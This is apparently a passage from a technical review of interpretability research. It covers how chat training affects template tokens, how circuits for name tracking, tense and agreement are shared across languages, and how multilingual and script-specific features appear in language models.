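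Forty percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. To test whether these positions affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues ran the upper half of the chat model on the base model's middle-layer activations, except at the template tokens, where they used the chat model's. This brought the predictions at least as close to the real chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features at every token, which had halved the gap over the first nine tokens they measured.

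The two interventions aren't quite equivalent, since one replaces whole activations and the other adds selected features. We should also expect large differences at template tokens simply because the base model had little training on them. Some "chat-specific" features could reflect this lack of training as much as a new ability. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now activates in different places, the kind of drift that Galichin and colleagues described.

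### What the tokens between turns contain

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the five tokens between the user's message and the answer. They used sparse autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma-3-4B when it answered as the usual assistant, played an assigned character or wrote a story. They also examined the words "you" and "I".

They wanted features that reflect the kind of text the model is about to write, so they reworded the prompts as a check. For example, they replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" in the role-play prompts. They discarded boundary features that no longer appeared in at least 40% of cases after the rewording. They also removed features that were equally common in every setting or had no consistent effect when amplified or suppressed.

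At the final line break, 18 features passed these tests in layer 9, 83 in layer 17 and 90 in layer 22. Features for tone or for concepts such as "teacher" were rare in the early layers and common in the later ones. This fits the idea that information about the coming answer accumulates at a token with no content of its own. We can't tell from these counts what share of all features at this token carry such information, because the filters selected features that differ between settings.

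One feature in layer 9 is active mostly at the line break just after the model's role word. It was active in 8% of the assistant conversations, 91–100% of the role-play conversations and every conversation in which the user asked for a story. It was active in only 20% of cases when the prompt supplied the opening of a story without asking for one. Suppressing the feature made the text sound more like the usual assistant. The model apparently represents the kind of answer it will give before it writes the first word.

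### Studying a chat model without its template

A comparison on plain text, like Pandere and colleagues' study of context and memory heads, supports claims about what chat training did to a mechanism on those prompts, but not about how much the mechanism matters when someone chats with the model. The role tokens may cause other heads to contribute, and a feature that usually activates on the tokens between turns can't do so if those tokens are missing. A refusal mechanism that has no effect in plain text, for example, could still matter in a conversation. Likewise, a base model may have a mechanism that doesn't appear inside a template, as the cue experiments show.

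Researchers who run a chat model with and without its template should use the same questions in both formats. They should also report the model's accuracy in each format without the cue or other manipulation, because a low rate of flipped answers means little if the model rarely answers correctly. If the template makes a difference, rewriting the same text without roles helps to show whether the role tokens are responsible. The measurement position also matters, because the last token is part of the question without the template and usually part of the template with it.

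The choice of sparse autoencoder matters more when the template is included. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on dialogues run together and cut into fixed-length blocks, and another on the same dialogues kept separate. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, with equal length limits, keeping the dialogues separate reduced reconstruction error by about a third over all tokens and by more than four-fifths on the special tokens. An autoencoder that seems accurate on average could therefore still misrepresent the template tokens, so researchers need to check its error on those tokens separately.

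## Name tracking, past tense and verb agreement across languages

Translating a question replaces nearly every word, whereas a chat template only adds tokens around it. Translation sometimes also changes what the model has to compute. For example, English verbs change form in the past tense ("walk" becomes "walked"), but Chinese verbs don't. Researchers can look for what makes a model reuse a mechanism by comparing tasks that need the same grammar in two languages with tasks that don't.

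### The name-tracking circuit in English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to translate the names and 15 templates of the indirect-object task into Chinese, and had native speakers check the translations. They first tested BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, which gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 100% of the English prompts and 95% of the Chinese ones.

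To see which heads were active, they counted how often each head's contribution to the residual stream passed a threshold on 50 prompts in each language. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72, compared with only 0.48 between English name tracking and an English past-tense task.

Many of the heads active in both English name tracking and the past-tense task were also active in Chinese name tracking, so part of the 0.72 correlation probably comes from general-purpose heads, like those Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't report the correlation between two sets of English prompts, so we can't tell how close 0.72 is to the highest correlation they could have expected.

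Path patching gave better evidence because it also showed what the heads do. Zhang and colleagues repeated Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 small analysis on BLOOM, once in each language, and found mostly the same heads in the same roles. BLOOM therefore seems to have one circuit for this task rather than one for each language.

### Similar circuits in separately trained models

Zhang and colleagues then compared GPT-2 small, an English model, with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same size and design. GPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.5% of the time, and CPM did so 84.5% of the time. Attention head numbers don't correspond across models, so the researchers could only compare what the heads do.

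The two circuits have nearly the same types of head. In CPM, for example, head 7.0 works as an S-inhibition head, and when the researchers disabled it, the name movers promoted both names instead of only the right one. But CPM has a copy suppression head in place of GPT-2's negative name movers. This head reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

Following the method used to find the GPT-2 circuit makes it easier to find the same types of attention head and to miss others. But the search also found the copy suppression head, so it could detect at least some differences from the GPT-2 circuit.

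The CPM result suggests that the same algorithm can appear in two languages without one model learning both at once. In both languages, the task sentences repeat one name and leave the other as the answer, and attention heads are well suited to detecting repeats and copying words. This may be enough to lead separate models to the same solution.

A multilingual model could have learned the same circuit twice, once for each language, but BLOOM uses the same heads for both. Perhaps this is because extending a circuit that already works is easier during training than building a second one. Name tracking is also well suited to sharing because the answer is already in the prompt, so the model needs little knowledge of either language's grammar to produce it.

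### Sentence structure first, language second

The same attention head can receive different information in different languages. Franco and colleagues traced the signals that direct a head's attention, using their method ACC++ on name-tracking prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the components were largely the same across languages, but many signals were specific to one language.

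Clustering the circuits by their edges and directions separated them mainly by name order, ABBA or BABA. Within each order, the circuits grouped by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others. Swapping the names in a sentence therefore changed the circuit more than translating the sentence with the names in the same order. Some signals must work across languages, or the circuits would have separated by language first.

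Franco and colleagues also checked whether more closely related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they averaged the distance between circuits for matching prompts and correlated the average with two measures from a linguistic database. The measures were syntactic distance, which compares the languages' grammar, and genetic distance, which reflects how closely they are related by descent.

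| Model | Correlation with syntactic distance | Correlation with genetic distance |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

These correlations are high, but four languages make only six pairs. Three pairs compare English with a Romance language and three compare two Romance languages, so the correlations could come almost entirely from English differing from the other three languages. The pairs also aren't independent, because each language appears in three of them. There are only 24 ways to match four languages to four sets of circuits, so even a perfect correlation would have about a 4% chance of arising by luck.

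The second model doesn't help much with this because it was tested on the same four languages. Related languages also share more spellings, which could make their signals similar even if grammar plays no role. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Past tense, which only English marks on the verb

Name tracking requires the same steps in English and Chinese, but forming the past tense doesn't. Zhang and colleagues used prompts such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". In the Chinese version, the model only has to repeat the verb. They switched from BLOOM to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which handled the Chinese prompts better, and used 62 regular English verbs and their translations.

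Zhang and colleagues found two groups of heads. The copy heads, 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13, promote the verb from the prompt in any of its forms, along with related words. The past-tense heads, 19.4 and 19.5, promote past forms in general, including unrelated ones such as "was". Head 19.4 was often active on English prompts but not on Chinese ones. The table shows the effects of disabling each group, and of disabling the MLP blocks in the last four layers. A verb's rank is its place in the model's list of likely next tokens.

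| Parts disabled | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense heads | right past form keeps about the same rank; present form rises 83 places | right verb rises 5 places |
| Copy heads | past form falls 142 places; present form falls 221 | verb falls 202 places |
| Late MLP blocks | right form ranked first: 58% → 18% | right verb ranked first: about 26% → 24% |

The copy heads matter in both languages. In English, the past-tense heads seem to suppress the present form, which isn't necessary in Chinese. Without the late MLP blocks, the model's accuracy at choosing between the English past and present forms fell from 97% to 47%, which is no better than guessing.

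The late MLP blocks are the clearest sign of a language-specific part. Disabling them lowered the Chinese score by the equivalent of one verb out of 62, so it can't have damaged the model in general. But the Chinese task required only copying, so the blocks might add the past-tense ending or help to produce English words of any kind.

An English prompt in which the verb keeps its form, such as "Now I walk. Today I also", could help distinguish between these explanations. If the model still answered "walk" without the late blocks, those blocks would probably be specific to inflection. If it failed, they would more likely be a general output stage for English.

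Another imbalance is that Zhang and colleagues could use path patching only in English, because it needs two prompts whose answers differ in tense and Chinese verbs don't change form with tense. This was bound to favour heads that distinguish English tenses. They found the copy heads with a different analysis, which measured how strongly each head promoted the verbs themselves.

### One direction for singular and plural in English and Spanish

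Subject-verb agreement is a better test of shared grammar, because many languages change the verb to match the subject. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied it in Gemma 2B with English and Spanish sentences. Each pair of prompts had one singular and one plural subject, so in English the next word should be "has" in one and "have" in the other.

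Activation patching gave similar results in both languages. Head 13.7 had the largest effect at the last token, head 17.4 also helped, and head 17.7 worked against the right answer. The main mechanism has two steps:

1. Head 13.7 writes the subject's number, singular or plural, along a single direction in the residual stream.
2. Neurons in later MLP blocks, and in the one in the same layer, read this direction and promote the matching verb forms.

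The most important of these for English is neuron 2069 in layer 13. It promotes plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when its value is negative. A single neuron can do both because Gemma's neurons can take large values of either sign. Neuron 2069 affects the Spanish verbs in the same way.

To test whether the direction matters in Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found it using only English sentences. They then added it to the output of head 13.7, or subtracted it, while the model read Spanish:

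$$a' = a \pm \alpha\, p_{\text{English}}$$

Here a is the head's output, p is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. In the paper's example, "son" and "eran" replaced "era" and "es" among the likely next words, while the others stayed much the same. Merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce such specific and opposite effects.

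The MLP block in layer 17 contributes more to the Spanish circuit than to the English one, partly through a neuron that is active only after plural subjects. This neuron promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and other languages, but not in English. As with past tense, the language-specific part of the circuit is near the output.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a matching head in Gemma 7B (22.6) and another in Gemma 2 2B (19.3). Steering was weaker in Gemma 2 2B. The English direction reduced that model's preference for the correct Spanish verb, but reversed it only for plural subjects. All three models come from the same developer, and English and Spanish have fairly similar grammar.

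A shared direction can coexist with Franco and colleagues' language-specific signals because ACC++ traces what makes a head attend to a particular word, while Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied what the head then outputs. A model could find the subject using different cues in each language and still represent "plural" the same way in all of them.

### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared far more languages in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Of their 29 languages, 24 change the present-tense verb to match the subject in the cases they tested, including Spanish, German, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't. English is in between, adding an ending only for "he", "she" or "it".

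Every prompt was a translation of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and the model had to supply the verb form. The clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the pronoun. Gidi and colleagues kept verbs whose two forms differed only in the last token. For instance, Spanish "meto" and "metes" can split into "met" plus "o" or "es". They also dropped prompts the model got wrong and left out a language for a given model if fewer than 50 prompts remained.

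They patched one attention head at a time and measured its effect in two ways. Minimal-pair recovery, the usual patching measure, is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb form over the competing one that the patch restores. It works only if the two forms differ. Target-logit recovery measures only the rise in the correct form's score, so it also works for Swedish, where "talar" is correct after every pronoun.

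A language's head signature is the set of effects of all the heads. Gidi and colleagues correlated the signatures of pairs of languages in the same model, ignoring the sign of each effect. The table gives the average correlation between languages that conjugate, using minimal-pair recovery. Each row has one figure for each direction of patching.

| Pronouns compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
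| I and you | 0.69, 0.63 |
| I and he | 0.60, 0.64 |
| we and they | 0.52, 0.50 |
| he and they | 0.54, 0.56 |

The overall average similarity is 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some pairs of languages share much less than others. The similarity extends beyond a few closely related languages. Similarity was lower and more variable when Gidi and colleagues used target-logit recovery. They take this as a sign that the models share most across languages in choosing the inflected form itself.

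### Languages that don't conjugate, and the case of English

With target-logit recovery, conjugating languages were more similar to each other than to non-conjugating languages in every model family. The non-conjugating languages weren't very similar to each other either.

English belongs to both groups, depending on the pronoun. Its signature was closer to those of the conjugating languages when the comparison involved "he", which requires the English verb to change, than when the verb stayed the same. This held in all six models, and the difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1.

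Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether the model has to perform the same grammatical operation than on which language it is processing. The English result supports this better than a comparison between Spanish and Swedish would, because both sides of the English comparison have the same vocabulary and amount of training data.

Noise offers another explanation for part of the pattern. If the verb is the same after both pronouns, changing the pronoun probably has little effect on the verb's score, so the measured effects of the heads will be small and unreliable. Unreliable signatures have low correlations even when the mechanisms are the same. A standard approximation is

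$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}$$

where r_AA is the correlation between two signatures from separate sets of prompts in language A, and r_BB is the same for language B. If both are 0.5, two languages with identical mechanisms would have an observed correlation of only about 0.5.

Gidi and colleagues don't report these within-language correlations, which would serve as a split-half ceiling. Such a ceiling is needed because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that English agreement circuits varied from one draw of words to the next, even though the circuits kept about 90% or more of the model's accuracy on average. Noise would also explain why non-conjugating languages don't resemble each other.

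Even so, noise can't produce the similarity that appears when English does need an ending, so the English evidence for that similarity is good. The evidence that the model uses a different mechanism when no ending is needed is weaker, because there may be hardly any agreement mechanism to compare in those cases.

### What the heads attend to, and other controls

Gidi and colleagues measured where the important heads attend just before the model produces the verb ending. These heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun in conjugating languages, compared with 18% in non-conjugating languages. This makes sense, since the pronoun determines the ending in conjugating languages.

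When a head was among the top 20 in two conjugating languages, its attention profiles in those languages had a similarity of about 0.93. This is weak evidence that the head has the same function in both, because even the average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages, which Gidi and colleagues treat as different, have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. Each profile has only three numbers, for attention to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and "everything else" receives most of the attention in both groups of languages.

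Further controls addressed other explanations:

- **Size.** Larger models didn't consistently show more or less similarity between languages.
- **Accuracy.** Languages that a model conjugated about equally well could still differ considerably in how similar their signatures were to those of other languages.
- **Chat training.** Instruction tuning changed the similarities only slightly and in no consistent direction, which fits the finding that chat models mostly keep the base model's heads.
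- **Training stage.** In BLOOM-1.7B, similarity generally rose between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps, so the shared pattern develops during training.

The study covers only attention heads, so it would miss differences in the MLP blocks, where both Zhang and colleagues and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found language-specific parts. The prompts are also more like grammar-book entries than ordinary sentences, and nearly all of them put the pronoun just before the verb. This shared layout may have raised the similarity, since the name-tracking circuits in mGPT depended more on layout than on language.

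### Moving grammatical directions between languages

Similar head signatures show that the same places in the model matter, and transferring their content directly tests whether it is compatible. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended Ferrando and Costa-jussà's kind of test to 15 languages and three constructions.

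| Construction | Prompt | Next word | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / men near the cabinet | is / are | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | 13 |
| Missing object | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | 7 |

In the last construction, "what" already stands for the thing she saw, so the sentence can end. After "that", the verb still needs an object.

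They used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction a for each layer and position in one language. If b is the activation for one prompt and s the activation for its partner, the intervention replaces b with

$$b + (s^{\top}a - b^{\top}a)\,a$$

This swaps the value along the direction a and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They then used the same direction, without further training, on pairs of prompts in other languages. The models were mGPT, Tiny Aya and two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

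The directions transferred between languages in every model, construction and position, with significantly larger effects than in two controls. One control tested a direction on unrelated answer words, such as "dog" and "run", and the other tested it on a different construction. Agreement directions still transferred when the researchers used other valid answers, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are", so these directions aren't tied to particular verbs. For the missing object, the advantage over unrelated words was mostly not significant when the answers were changed.

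Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured grammatical distance using a database of properties such as word order. In a regression that accounted for differences between models and between individual languages, greater distance predicted weaker transfer at all nine positions they analysed. Language family was a less useful predictor, because transfer within a family was reliably stronger only at some positions for agreement and gender, and at none for the missing object.

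This is much broader evidence than six language pairs, but it doesn't show that grammar is the cause. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues found that measures of these similarities were too closely correlated to separate their effects. Shared tokens can't fully explain the transfer, because some also occurred between languages with different scripts.

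The experiment also offers evidence on why one model uses the same parts for several languages. If models shared mechanisms because their capacity was limited, smaller models should have shown more transfer. Boguraev and colleagues expected this but found no reliable effect of size, though they tested only four small models, so an effect is still possible.

The amount of training data wasn't a good explanation either. In mGPT, some languages were hubs, meaning that directions transferred well both to and from them. Languages with grammar similar to that of many others were more likely to be hubs, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. Correlations with the amount of training data were 0.20 and 0.23 for two constructions but 0.72 for pronoun gender, so data may still matter there. Each correlation is based on 7 to 13 languages.

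### Training models on chosen pairs of languages

Researchers can study linguistic distance in a more controlled way by choosing a model's languages before training it. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models, each on one of 15 first languages, and then added English. They collected 64 million sentences for each language and removed sentences that mixed languages, so that differences in the amount of text or in borrowed English couldn't explain the results. They also varied when they introduced English.

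The overlap across languages in the neurons that matter for English grammar followed linguistic distance. This relationship was stronger when English was introduced later in training, which made the first language more dominant. Sharing therefore seems to depend on how training proceeds as well as on the grammar a model has to learn. But the first languages differ in more than grammar, since seven of them don't use the Latin alphabet.

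### Whether sharing follows the operation or the language

If the grammatical operation matters more than the language, two languages performing the same operation should share more than two operations in one language. BLOOM's name-tracking results allow part of this comparison:

| Correlation between head activity | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | not reported | 0.72 |
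| Different tasks | 0.48 | not reported |

The difference between 0.72 and 0.48 is in the expected direction. But translated prompts also keep the same layout and people, while the past-tense prompts share neither. Franco and colleagues' clusters suggest that layout can matter more than language even when the task stays the same. The missing figure for different tasks in different languages would help show how much of each correlation comes from general-purpose heads.

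Past tense and verb agreement give further evidence that a model reuses parts for what languages have in common and adds parts for what they don't. Qwen uses the same copying heads in English and Chinese but has separate parts for the past-tense ending, which only English needs. When an English verb marks agreement, the mechanism resembles those for other languages.

However, the operation can't be the only factor. In Boguraev and colleagues' number-agreement experiment, directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar, even though every language marked singular and plural on the verb. Needing the same operation seems to make sharing possible, and the similarity of the languages affects how much is shared. None of these comparisons shows that the operation always has the larger effect.

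Comparing Icelandic with Swedish and Turkish would help show whether head signatures depend more on the operation or on how closely the languages are related. Icelandic is closely related to Swedish and unrelated to Turkish, but it conjugates its verbs as Turkish does, while Swedish doesn't in these prompts. If the operation matters more, Icelandic's head signature should be closer to Turkish's than to Swedish's, even after correcting for noise. Gidi and colleagues already have data on all three languages, though they don't single out this comparison.

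## Features that respond to a meaning in several languages

A model could have separate features for "small", "petit" and "小", or one feature for all three. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and traced how it reached each answer.

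### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and relies on a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features can stand in for the block's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If h is the input to the MLP block in layer ℓ, the features z and the predicted output m̂ in layer ℓ′ are

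$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}} h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W^{\ell\to\ell'}_{\text{dec}} z_\ell + b^{\ell'}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. As with an autoencoder, a penalty keeps most features inactive on any one token. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

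Replacing the MLP blocks with these features gives a replacement model, which is easier to trace but doesn't match the original exactly. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. With those patterns held fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is the product of what the first writes, how much of it reaches the second, and the direction the second responds to. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these effects as edges. The researchers remove the weak nodes and edges, then manually group features with related meanings.

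The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues test each graph by changing the features in Haiku itself. They say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are the successes.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The three graphs have much the same structure:

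1. At the word for "small", features in the early layers represent its size.
2. At the last token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite.
3. These lead to "say large" features, which are active in all three languages.
4. Separately, features that detect the language, partly from the quotation mark that opens the answer, activate features that select the word in that language.

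The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Twenty are active on all three prompts, but only ten have enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The amount of sharing therefore depends on whether we count all active features or only those that matter for the answer.

The graphs don't fully explain how the request for an opposite turns "small" into "large". The antonym features seem to act by changing where attention heads attend, but the graphs don't show how attention patterns are computed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to include attention patterns.

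### Changing the operation, the word and the language

Lindsey and colleagues tested each part of the mechanism by suppressing one group of features and activating another in its place.

| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features activated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | size | temperature, from an English prompt about "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
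| Output language | the prompt's language | another language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two tests are good evidence that the features do the same job in each language, because features found in English produced appropriate French and Chinese answers. The synonym features had to be set unnaturally high, to about six times their activation in the original synonym prompt. But the answer started to change at about four times that activation in every language, including English, so the need for such high activation doesn't seem to come from using the features in a different language.

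The researchers also checked how each change affected other features. Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence, although they come from one simple question.

### Sharing by layer and model size

To see whether sharing goes beyond such examples, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the features active anywhere in each version. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were more often shared.

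Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high. This suggests that sharing grows with size, but the comparison covers only two models, each with its own transcoder, and a better transcoder might also find more shared features. Boguraev et al. and Gidi et al. found no consistent effect of size in open models, though they measured grammatical directions and attention heads rather than features.

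English still has a special role in Haiku. The multilingual "say large" features promote the English words directly, and often more strongly than their translations, which depend more on language-specific features. The features for an English quotation mark also promote English "large" indirectly, by suppressing other features that would lower its score and raise those of its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. Others have used the logit lens to argue that middle layers work in English, which the next section discusses.

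### Training models with less English, or none

English might have this role because it dominates the training data, and the shared features might also depend on that dominance. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of the models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English's share of the training text ranged from 90% to 20% across these four, and the other languages split the rest equally. The researchers then trained a transcoder for each model on equal amounts of text in each language.

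They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. If p is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

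Harrasse and colleagues also trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and no English. Its scores rose and fell across the layers in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6. This is strong evidence that a model can develop middle layers that languages share without English or any other dominant language. They call the pattern an architectural property, but their four-layer models didn't show it, so it also needs enough depth.

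The score is an imperfect measure of shared meaning because it doesn't compare translations. A feature for digits or full stops would score close to 1 without representing any concept that the languages express in different words. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of translated and unrelated paragraphs handles this problem better.

In the attribution graphs for prompts such as a list of seasons that ends in "are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features that were active in several languages. Circuits for predicting function words were largely specific to one language, which makes sense when the word's form depends on the grammar around it.

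As the share of English in the training mix grew, the overlap between other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84%, while the non-English languages overlapped with one another by 89%. Training on more English can therefore increase the overlap with English without being the reason that the languages share features.

### How the model selects an output language

In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the output language depends mainly on a few features in the last layers, some of which are active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. These last-layer features take input from early features and from the tokens themselves, so a model can carry the identity of the language past the shared middle layers.

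The researchers set one language's late features to zero and added those of another, taken from a translated prompt. The word in the new language moved well up the model's ranking, but usually became the top prediction only after further changes or a search over intervention strengths. The late features clearly influence the output language, but they don't seem to control it alone. Lindsey and colleagues changed Haiku's output language by editing early features instead, which is consistent with the late features taking input from the early ones.

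Dominant languages had fewer of these frequently active features. Harrasse and colleagues see this as a sign that English is the default output and needs less explicit marking, in line with the result from Haiku.

### Why performance is weaker outside English

Shared middle layers leave open why models usually do better in English. To look for the cause, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on Arabic, Chinese and German, adapted its transcoder to each new version, and compared the features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that promote the target language became stronger. Their explanation has three parts:

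- The late features for non-English words are too weak.
- The groups of features in the middle layers that lead to them are also weak.
- The tokenizer cuts some words into small pieces, so the early layers have to put them back together.

The last problem affects Arabic most. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it often split Arabic words into fragments, and the model used the layers up to layer 3 to reassemble them.

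The feature comparison shows how the model improved, which may differ from why it was originally worse. Training on more Arabic would strengthen Arabic output features even if weak output features hadn't caused the original problem. The researchers have some causal evidence, since activating the changed features helped the model find the right answer in a number of examples. But they used only one tokenizer. Training the same model with a tokenizer that keeps Arabic words whole would show how much of the gap comes from tokenization.

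### Features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammatical features in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. Their method had four steps:

1. Take sentences in the 23 languages from a collection with grammatical labels, such as "plural" or "past".
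2. For each concept and language, train a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations in layer 16.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, and use gradients to find the 32 features that most affect each classifier.
4. Compare these sets of features between languages.

For a given concept, the sets overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Sets for different concepts shared only 14% of their multilingual features on average, so most of the sharing isn't due to features that matter for grammar in general. Masculine and singular were among the pairs that shared more (41%), probably because many languages express both in one word ending.

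The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya. Together with Harrasse and colleagues' results, this suggests that shared features develop whether or not one language dominates the training data.

Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the Llama classifiers' accuracy to an average of 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 64%. Most of the information the classifiers use therefore comes from a small group of widely shared features.

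But a classifier can rely on information that the model never uses. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. During each translation, they set a single feature for number, gender or tense to an unusually high or low value. For many concepts, this often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past, and rarely changed the other grammatical properties.

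This is much better evidence that the model uses the features, and it extends the earlier finding that one direction for grammatical number controls verbs in both English and Spanish. But the control was far from complete. For some concepts, a single feature often had too little effect. On more natural sentences, the researchers had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and some outputs were nonsense. Features with a large effect on a classifier also didn't always affect what the model wrote.

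### Features tied to one language or script

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched instead for features specific to one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, they examined about two million features in Llama-3.2-1B and found 540 that were frequently active in one of 15 languages and much less active in the rest. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others. English was an exception. Activating a language's features could also make the model write in that language, though stronger activation made the text less coherent.

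Most of the 540 features were in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues, by contrast, found early layers to be language-specific. The difference may arise because Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that were active in at least 98% of a language's examples, which would exclude most early-layer features that respond to particular words.

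Features that seem specific to one language sometimes respond to others. A feature labeled "Turkish" also responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and one labeled "Japanese" responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked what such features respond to in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order, and searched again for the neurons and features associated with each language.

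In Llama-3.2-1B, the sets for the original and romanized text typically overlapped by less than 0.3. The romanized sets also barely overlapped with the English ones, so the model didn't treat Hindi in Latin letters as English. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap with the unshuffled text often exceeded 0.7. This roughly indicates how stable the sets are when the tokens stay the same, so noise is unlikely to explain the low overlap after romanization.

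The larger models translated romanized text fairly well, but their overlaps remained low, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the effect either. The features that identify a language therefore seem to depend heavily on its script. Some of the effect could still come from the automatic romanization, which may not match how people usually type these languages.

The paper's title claims more than this, but the selection method excludes the features most likely to represent shared meanings. Verma and colleagues chose units with low entropy across languages, whereas Harrasse and colleagues' multilingual features have high entropy. This method would exclude a feature that responded to "small" in every language and script. The results are therefore compatible with script-specific features near the input and output and shared ones in between. Researchers could test the shared ones by giving Haiku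 the antonym question in romanized Chinese and checking whether the same size and antonym features still determine the answer.

### Whether shared features can stand in for one another

Many of these studies count a feature as shared if it is active, meaning its value is above zero, in both languages. This is a weak test because some features are active on almost any text. Others may respond to the same concept in both languages but have different typical values in each. Suppose a feature averages 2 on English and 8 on French, and later parts of the model respond only when its value is above 5. Putting the English value into the French prompt would stop that response, even though the feature is active in both languages. Later components may also use the same feature differently depending on the language.

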